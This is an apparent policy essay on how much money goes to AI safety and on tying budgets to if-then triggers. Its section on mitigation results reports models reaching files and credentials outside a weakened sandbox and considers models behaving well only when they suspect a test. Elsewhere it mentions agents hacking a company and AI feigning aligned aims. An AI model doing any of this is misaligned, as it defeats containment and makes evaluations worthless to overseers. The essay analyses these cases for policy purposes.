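Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety field who studies technology culture, maps the groups that warn of AI catastrophe. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.88 billion. Her map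 is useful for seeing who funds whom, but the total includes both past and projected grants, so it is a poor measure of what donors spend in a year.

### What governments spend

In October 2026, Britain announced about £600 million ($800 million), mostly to defend against health and security threats from AI. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the biggest share will go to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against germs. AISI will get an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a wider package, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presents as a way to help British AI firms grow.

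The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, says that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for CAISI. The $10 million was a maximum, since the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* says "up to" $10 million.

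The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Some of this money would pay for tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. But CAISI's job also includes studying Chinese models and promoting American AI abroad, so only part of its budget is for safety. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. It was not yet law, and Congress can authorise spending without providing the money.

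Spending on AI safety is tiny next to investment in AI itself. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that the International Energy Agency expected $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030. Spread over five years, that would be $800 billion a year, more than 400 times what the bulletin expects donors to give to AI safety in 2026. AI companies and their investors could therefore pay for far more safety work if they chose to. The ratio doesn't show what the right safety budget would be, because data centres also do work unrelated to AI and buildings full of chips cost more than researchers.

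### What companies promised

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI and pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI still does safety research, but no public record shows that it kept the pledge.

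The promise was for a fixed amount, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew anyway. If that computing power has grown tenfold since 2023, 20% of the 2023 total would be 2% of the current total.

A 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. No public record shows that a leading company has done this. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. None of these categories separates safety work from work that makes AI more capable. The 5% share for safety in Gan's model is an assumption.

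UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. A third of that would be about £530 million, compared with £120 million in new money for AISI, although some of the £1.6 billion may also go to safety.

Any pledge of this kind would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but Gan warns that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. A company could therefore meet a target partly by relabeling existing work as safety research.

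### How much goes to finding dangers and how much to reducing them

The shares of the total that go to identification and to mitigation can't be calculated from the records, because funders classify their grants by subject, such as biosecurity or model safety, and most subjects include both kinds of work. Some of the larger sums can be sorted by purpose.

| Money | Amount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
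| Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million over three years | Identification |
| CAISI | About $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Mostly identification, with some trade promotion |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | $160 million | Mitigation |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Over £27 million for about 60 projects | Mitigation |
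| British countermeasures against germs | £65 million | Mitigation |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Both |
| New money for AISI | £120 million | Both |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Over $130 million | Not clear |
| AI companies' own safety work | Not published | Not clear |

Spending is hard to sort into identification and mitigation because some organizations do both. Redwood Research develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if their goals are unsafe, which is mitigation, but it also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which is identification. The AI Security Institute likewise combines testing with research into solutions. The Alignment Project is easier to classify as mitigation, because the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard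 AI development* describes the project's purpose as making sure AI acts as people intend.

The OpenAI Foundation puts independent testing, industry standards and basic research under one heading, model safety. Counting all of that as identification would give a very different split from counting it all as mitigation. The three Coefficient Giving grants in the table total about $300 million, more than half of it for mitigation, but the organisation chose to highlight these grants, so they may not be typical.

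Some AI safety money goes to politics rather than directly to identifying or reducing risks. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors have spent $48 million on American election races in the current cycle. This spending will reduce the risk indirectly if the politicians it supports pass effective laws, but otherwise it will do nothing for safety.

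### What mitigation has bought so far

The clearest results concern how AI models behave in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a very different task from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories in which AI systems behaved well, and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped.

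When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A funder who looked only at the test score would have thought both kinds of training worked.

Seven months later, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, since some methods carry over to new situations and many don't. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which will, so it is risky to assume that doubling alignment training would make a model twice as safe.

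The most striking improvement came in a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported that month. Claude Opus 5.5, which came before Mythos 5.2, had already reached 3.3%.

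Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the new model's tendencies were no better than the old one's, but it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios, it would misbehave in 39% of the remaining 8%, which is 3.1% of the total and matches the result Anthropic got. There is no evidence that this happened, and better training may well explain most of the fall, but the score alone isn't enough to rule out this explanation.

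Even if the whole improvement is real, nobody has shown which spending produced it. Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5 in many ways, and Anthropic hasn't published what it spent on the part of the training that made the difference. If METR's reviewers are right that the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, then mitigation isn't responsible for most of today's safety, which will shrink as models improve.

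### From a test score to a catastrophe

A test score can't show how far the spending behind it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The effect of a dollar depends on several links:

effect of a dollar on the risk = (change in tests per dollar) × (change in real behaviour per change in tests) × (change in risk per change in real behaviour)

Researchers have good evidence about how training changes a model's test results, but seldom about what the training cost. They have much less evidence about how training changes behaviour in real use, and almost none about how that behaviour affects the chance of a catastrophe.

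The drop in break-outs could lower the risk of catastrophe a lot or hardly at all, depending on how likely each break-out is to cause one. Suppose AI systems get a million chances to break out of their limits, and they do so as often as the two models did in Anthropic's test. There would be 390,000 break-outs at the old rate and 31,000 at the new one. If each has the same small, independent chance q of leading to catastrophe, the total risk from n break-outs is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

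| Chance that one break-out causes a catastrophe | Total risk at the old rate | Total risk at the new rate | Fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 27% | 71 percentage points |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.39% | 0.03% | 0.36 percentage points |

The same success in the laboratory could lower the risk a lot, a little or not at all. If the improvement had cost $100 million, each percentage point of safety would have cost about $1.4 million in the middle row and about $280 million in the bottom row. These numbers are invented, and real break-outs wouldn't be independent of one another. Nobody has measured the true value of q, so Jones had to assume how far spending could lower the risk.

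Spending on other kinds of mitigation is also easier to measure than its effect on risk. A government can count the vaccines it has stockpiled or the laboratories it has built. To know how much these lower the chance of human extinction, it would also need to know how likely an engineered pandemic is, how bad it would be and how well the preparations would work.

### Why more money may buy less

Even if past spending worked well, further spending might not. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of yearly spending, an extra dollar at $1.8 billion a year raises that chance about 30% as much as it did at $550 million. But researchers can now study much more capable models and use AI to help with their work, which may make each dollar more effective. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, but this is a funder's judgement of its own grants, and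 it calls the amount it gives only a "proxy" for such opportunities.

The shortage of skilled people is easier to document. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and check the projects. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they want to fund. All three posts are partly recruitment notices, which is a reason to stress the shortage. But Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have also struggled to keep their staff.

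According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving has 70 staff for about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, or roughly $14 million per person. If share sales brought in another $2 billion a year, funders would need about 140 more staff to keep the same ratio. They could instead check each grant less carefully. Coefficient Giving has already shortened its investigations, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI is close, but it leaves less time to judge whether a project is likely to succeed.

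Extra money can also go into higher pay for the same people. If a research group's budget doubles and salaries rise by half, it can employ only a third more staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay more so that they can compete for talent, and it hopes that some staff at AI companies will leave to start safety projects. Higher pay helps most when it attracts people who were working on AI capabilities. A researcher who leaves a company's safety team to do similar work at a charity may be more independent, but the move doesn't increase the total amount of safety work.

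### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Work on identifying risks can have the same effect, because a test that shows how close AI is to a dangerous ability also gives developers a score to improve.

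Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and a research programme would cut it by a tenth, or 2 percentage points. Suppose also that each extra month of preparation before dangerous AI arrives lowers the risk by 1 point. If the programme also brought dangerous AI forward by one month, it would lower the risk by only 1 point. Bringing it forward by two months would cancel the benefit, and three months would leave the risk 1 point higher than it would have been without the programme.

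Nobody has good estimates of these delays, and they surely differ between projects. Research on stopping a model from deceiving its users might also make the model more useful to customers, while a stockpile of protective masks does not speed up AI progress. These spillovers are a reason to judge each project by what it does rather than treat all "AI safety" spending as equally good. They also give mitigation outside the AI system an advantage that simple cost comparisons can leave out.

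### What evidence would narrow the gap

Companies could start by publishing how much computing power and how many staff they devote to safety, using definitions that an outside auditor could check. They could separately list safety work that also improves capability. Without these figures, nobody can calculate what any improvement in safety cost, though the figures wouldn't show whether the spending worked.

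Developers could also run experiments that vary the amount of mitigation. For example, they could train copies of the same model with no alignment training, a fixed amount, and four times that amount, and record what each version cost. A separate team would write new tests after the training had finished, so that nobody could train for them. If the rate of misbehaviour fell from 40% to 20% with the smaller amount and only to 18% with the larger, the developer would know that more of the same training achieved little for its cost. Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of training in a similar way, but they didn't measure what a larger budget would achieve.

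Companies could help show whether tests predict real behaviour by reporting how many unauthorised actions their models take per million ordinary tasks, how many of these the safeguards catch and how many cause harm. If models that behave better in tests also behave better in use, the tests deserve more trust. Researchers could also compare runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. This would help only partly, since a model may suspect a test without saying so.

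Charities could test how much their grants achieve by awarding some of them by lottery. Coefficient Giving, for example, expects to keep turning down good proposals. If it had 40 that seemed about equally good and money for only 20, it could pick 20 at random and compare what the two groups had achieved two years later. Many of the rejected researchers would probably find other funding, which would mean that the grants had added less than they seemed to.

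These studies could show which projects change the behaviour of real systems, how much they cost, and how quickly the returns fall as budgets grow, but none would directly measure the chance of an existential catastrophe. A model such as Jones's could then use evidence on how spending affects behaviour, though it would still have to assume how behaviour affects the risk of catastrophe.

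## Whether budgets can follow the evidence

A society can commit a little money now and promise more if warning signs specified in advance appear, even if it doesn't yet know how large the risk from AI is or how far spending lowers it. People who expect danger soon can accept this because they think the larger payments will start soon, and sceptics can accept it because they think those payments will never be required. The plan works only if the signs appear early enough and the society then spends the money it promised.

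### If-then commitments

A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action or release of money. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes one that worked. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the United States would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed to look for sustained spread from person to person. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and advised against alerting the president.

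Holden Karnofsky helped develop a similar idea for AI, the if-then commitment, which he explained in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone through making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a degree but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The trigger is met if the model would give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

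The ideal test, letting novices try to build the weapon, would be unsafe to run. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless germs, or sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may still not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that developers act when tests show the capability may be near. The buffer matters a great deal because a model just below the 10% line could still give a determined attacker nearly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

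Several companies acted on a similar principle in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. The safeguards may have come before they were needed, since models from that period gave novices no significant help in the later trial. Using a buffer inevitably means introducing some safeguards too early.

Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. Governments could use the same approach. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, notes that the approach resembles a proposed policy "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a demonstrated harm, to responses.

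### What to measure and how to hold the money

Karnofsky's trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The alternative is a risk threshold, the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm. Suppose a society accepts at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance that a model helps someone carry out a mass killing. If 100 people a year would try, each can have at most a 1-in-10-million chance of succeeding with the model's help.

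A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but using one means estimating how many people would try and how often they would succeed. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested, as a compromise, that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Funders can tie money to either kind of threshold. With a staged grant, a funder might promise $10 million, pay $2 million at the start, and pay the rest only if certain conditions are met. Some of these conditions should concern the project's results, because growing danger is a poor reason to spend more on a method that has failed. Another option is a reserve, which a legislature or donor approves in advance and an agency can spend as soon as the threshold is reached. The drawback is that the money can't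 be used for anything else in the meantime.

### How early the trigger must be

Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months, and the response takes a year. The capability will double three times while people prepare, so they have to start when it is at an eighth of the dangerous level:

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−response time / doubling time) = dangerous level × 2^(−12/4) = dangerous level / 8

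At that point the model is still far from dangerous, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to pay.

In practice nobody would know the exact speed, and progress might stop. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be three, four or six months, and progress has a 20% chance of stopping for good before each doubling. An alarm is false if the capability never reaches the dangerous level.

| Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Warning if the capability doubles every four months | Chance of a late response, if the danger arrives | Chance that the alarm is false |
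|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 months | 100% | 20% |
| 1/4 | 8 months | 67% | 36% |
| 1/8 | 12 months | 33% | 49% |
| 1/16 | 16 months | 0% | 59% |

Moving the trigger later prevents false alarms but makes late responses more likely. Errors in a test can have the same effect as moving the trigger. If the test makes a model look half as capable as it is, a trigger set at an eighth will not go off until the model's actual capability reaches a quarter.

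The best trigger point depends on how much acting too early would waste and how much harm acting too late would do. Suppose the capability is now at a sixteenth of the dangerous level and the response costs 10 units. Waiting until the capability reaches an eighth saves 2 units on average, because progress might stop first, but creates a 14% chance that the danger arrives before the response is ready. Starting now is therefore better if being late would do harm equivalent to more than about 15 units, as an existential catastrophe certainly would.

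Spending the money in stages makes an early start cheaper. Suppose the first four months of the response are spent on plans and contracts that cost 1 unit, and the other eight on construction that costs 9. If planning starts at a sixteenth and construction starts at an eighth, the response is never late, and its average cost falls from 10 units to 8.2 (1 + 0.8 × 9).

Slow institutions need a much earlier trigger. If a legislature needs a year to approve the money, the whole response takes two years, and the trigger has to be six doublings early, at a sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. A reserve would avoid the wait for approval, so the trigger could be set at an eighth. Testing models only every six months adds one and a half doublings, which moves the trigger from an eighth to about a twenty-third.

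All of this assumes steady growth in something people can measure. The length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete at least tripled in the year to late 2025, so it doubled at least once every eight months. But task length measures useful work, and there is no agreed scale for danger.

### Deciding what to pay for

A trigger is of little use unless the government knows what to fund when it is met. Many governments keep a risk register, which ranks hazards by their likelihood and potential damage. Comparing AI with floods and pandemics can keep a government from funding whatever is in the news. But the ranking needs a probability, and the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament would score extinction from AI eight times as high as the superforecasters would.

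*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, offers a way around this. It starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each kind, it defines three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looks for scenarios that cover every combination.

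They then listed 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, they asked whether an action would apply, whether a government could carry it out in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much the action would help and what harm it might do to others. A government can use the answers to find its gaps and decide which to fill first.

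The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice, so the results are illustrations. Under nearly every decision rule they tried, the two highest-ranked actions were getting institutions to respond quickly and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change how the crisis ended. Getting institutions to respond quickly met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of AI systems met it in 32%.

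In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 actions had no substitute, so leaving out one of them could make the whole response fail. A government that paid for half of the actions might therefore get much less than half of the protection, which weakens the case for committing a little now. It would do better to fund the complete plan for one kind of crisis than a few actions for each kind.

The method can help a government decide what it should be able to do, but it also lacks triggers for when to invest, which the paper calls "a real limit". If-then commitments could supply those triggers.

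### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has begun to set up some of the institutions that could help budgets follow the evidence. In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has no legal powers of its own, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

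The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle rapid advances in AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. These subjects include misuse and loss of control but largely exclude a gradual loss of human influence. The council had not published the report by early December, and the 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

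The task force has so far produced a set of dates. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they have now agreed to do:

- By December 31, 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
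- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments links a level of danger to an action or a sum of money, although they do create roles for people who could judge whether such a level had been reached.

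### Thresholds that move

Companies have had thresholds for longer and have changed them. In 2024, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause developing and releasing its models if its safeguards weren't ready. Under the February 2026 version, any slowdown depends on verifiable measures by its rivals, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

Pressure from less careful rivals is a reasonable argument for this, and Karnofsky had suggested that early commitments could contain an "escape clause" for that situation. But if every company has such a clause, the trigger may never slow anyone down. Suppose a company will pause only if all five rivals do too, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of pausing. The company will pause only 59% of the time.

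Policies also differ in how much they leave to judgement. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI's 2024 policy barred the release of any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's policy that year defined dangerous capabilities but let the company choose the safeguards case by case. Anyone who trusts OpenAI's risk rating can tell whether the company broke its rule, but it is much harder to show that Google DeepMind chose the wrong safeguards.

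People may also stop noticing that AI has reached a threshold that would once have worried them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers for a pause that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. AI models have since met or nearly met all of these triggers, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. That could be right even if some of the triggers were poor signs of danger. Without a written record from 2020, it is hard to tell whether people are less worried because they have learned more or because they have got used to how AI behaves.

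### Who decides, and who still cares

Panjabi notes that the September accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. A company has an obvious reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor if it would lose months of sales by admitting that its model had reached a threshold. Even an honest evaluator may be unsure or reach a conclusion late. METR's November review found only that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold, and the review's delay of almost four months would be nearly one doubling period in the lead-time example.

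A government has its own interest in whether a trigger is met. A president who wanted fast AI development might prefer that none was, while one who wanted more power over the companies might prefer the opposite. Officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House also finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check what result would count as a warning.

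Even when everyone accepts a warning, politicians may move on before they pay for a response. Panjabi wants more screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but in October he wrote that a bipartisan Senate bill had not moved since January. Politicians can also stay focused on an old danger. Of the 15 scenarios in a mid-2000s list for US national emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, and the list shaped the country's preparations long after the threats had changed.

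Panjabi's own triggers show how hard it is to wait for a sign. He proposes three, each with a matching action:

| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testers attack models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed DNA sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers add watermarks and tracing to biological design tools |
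| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories screen more orders |

The signs are specific, but detecting them requires some of the same actions they are meant to trigger. Without tracing, for instance, a supplier might never learn that AI had designed the sequence. Much of this work should therefore start before anyone detects a sign.

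### Dangers that give no useful sign

A trigger can fail even if everyone is honest and attentive, because the danger may increase suddenly. If a new model goes straight from a sixteenth of the dangerous level to the full level, a trigger set at an eighth gives no warning. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting expected strong reasoning abilities to emerge unevenly and in pieces, which would give some notice. But some warned that even partial advances could have very large effects.

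Triggers are also poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly. Karnofsky says that if-then commitments are meant for preventable dangers, and that risks made up of many smaller incidents may be better handled by noticing the incidents and reacting. A gradual loss of human influence fits that description, and anyone setting a threshold for it would have to decide in advance how much loss was too much.

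These are good reasons to keep some protection at all times, just as a city keeps a fire service before anyone sees smoke. They also limit how small the first commitment can be. If a society thinks half of the danger would come without warning, money held back until a warning appears can help only with the other half.

### Making the promise hold

To deal with fading attention, a legislature could approve a reserve in advance and let an agency spend it when the trigger went off, with no further vote. The World Bank tried something similar with the pandemic insurance it launched in 2017. The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died in a second country. It paid almost $200 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

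A funding rule is less likely to miss a danger if any one of several warning signs can release some money. If three independent signs each have a 70% chance of detecting a danger in time, the chance that at least one does is 97%. But if each also has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. It therefore makes sense for a single sign to release only a small first payment, and for larger sums to require a second sign or a quick outside review.

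Outside judges would help with the conflict of interest, as long as the companies they judge can't choose and dismiss them. The auditors due by December 31 don't meet this condition, because each company hires its own. Karnofsky expected the approach to depend on qualified auditors and regulation in the long run. The European Union and California already require companies to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027, but a report does little good unless the government that receives it can investigate and respond.

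Some spending needs no trigger because it would be useful in almost any future. The Federation of American Scientists calls such steps "no-regrets" actions. They include building the government's ability to test AI, rehearsing emergencies and creating a central office to coordinate the response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* adds two low-cost steps: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. During the 2007–08 financial crisis and Covid-19, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

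This is the easiest part of the proposal to defend, but it can't replace triggers. A list of things that are useful in any case leaves out the expensive measures people disagree about, which are worthwhile only if the danger is real.

### A record that would show whether triggers work

The Cambodian case is one success, in which the trigger helped to dismiss a false alarm. To learn whether triggers work for AI, someone would have to publish each one before it was needed, stating the test, who would judge it, what action would follow and what money was committed. They would later record when the trigger went off, when the money reached the people doing the work, and whether the danger followed. They would also need to record harm that came without an alarm.

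Triggers for an existential catastrophe should rarely go off, so most of the evidence about whether responses are ready in time would have to come from triggers for smaller problems, such as a safeguard failing more often than its developer allows. If 20 of these went off and the response was ready in time for all of them, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a late-response rate above about 14%. It would be weaker evidence about larger dangers, where the response costs more and there is more pressure to ignore the trigger.

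Governments could also hold drills, in which an official declares a mock trigger and records how long the first payment takes. The lead-time formula could then use a measured response time instead of a guess. If a payment expected to take one month took six, the trigger would have to be set earlier.

The record should also include every change to a threshold and how close the best model was to it at the time. A company that raises its threshold two years before any model comes near it may have learned something. If it raises the threshold in the month its new model reaches the old threshold, it should have to show an outside judge what new evidence justified the change.
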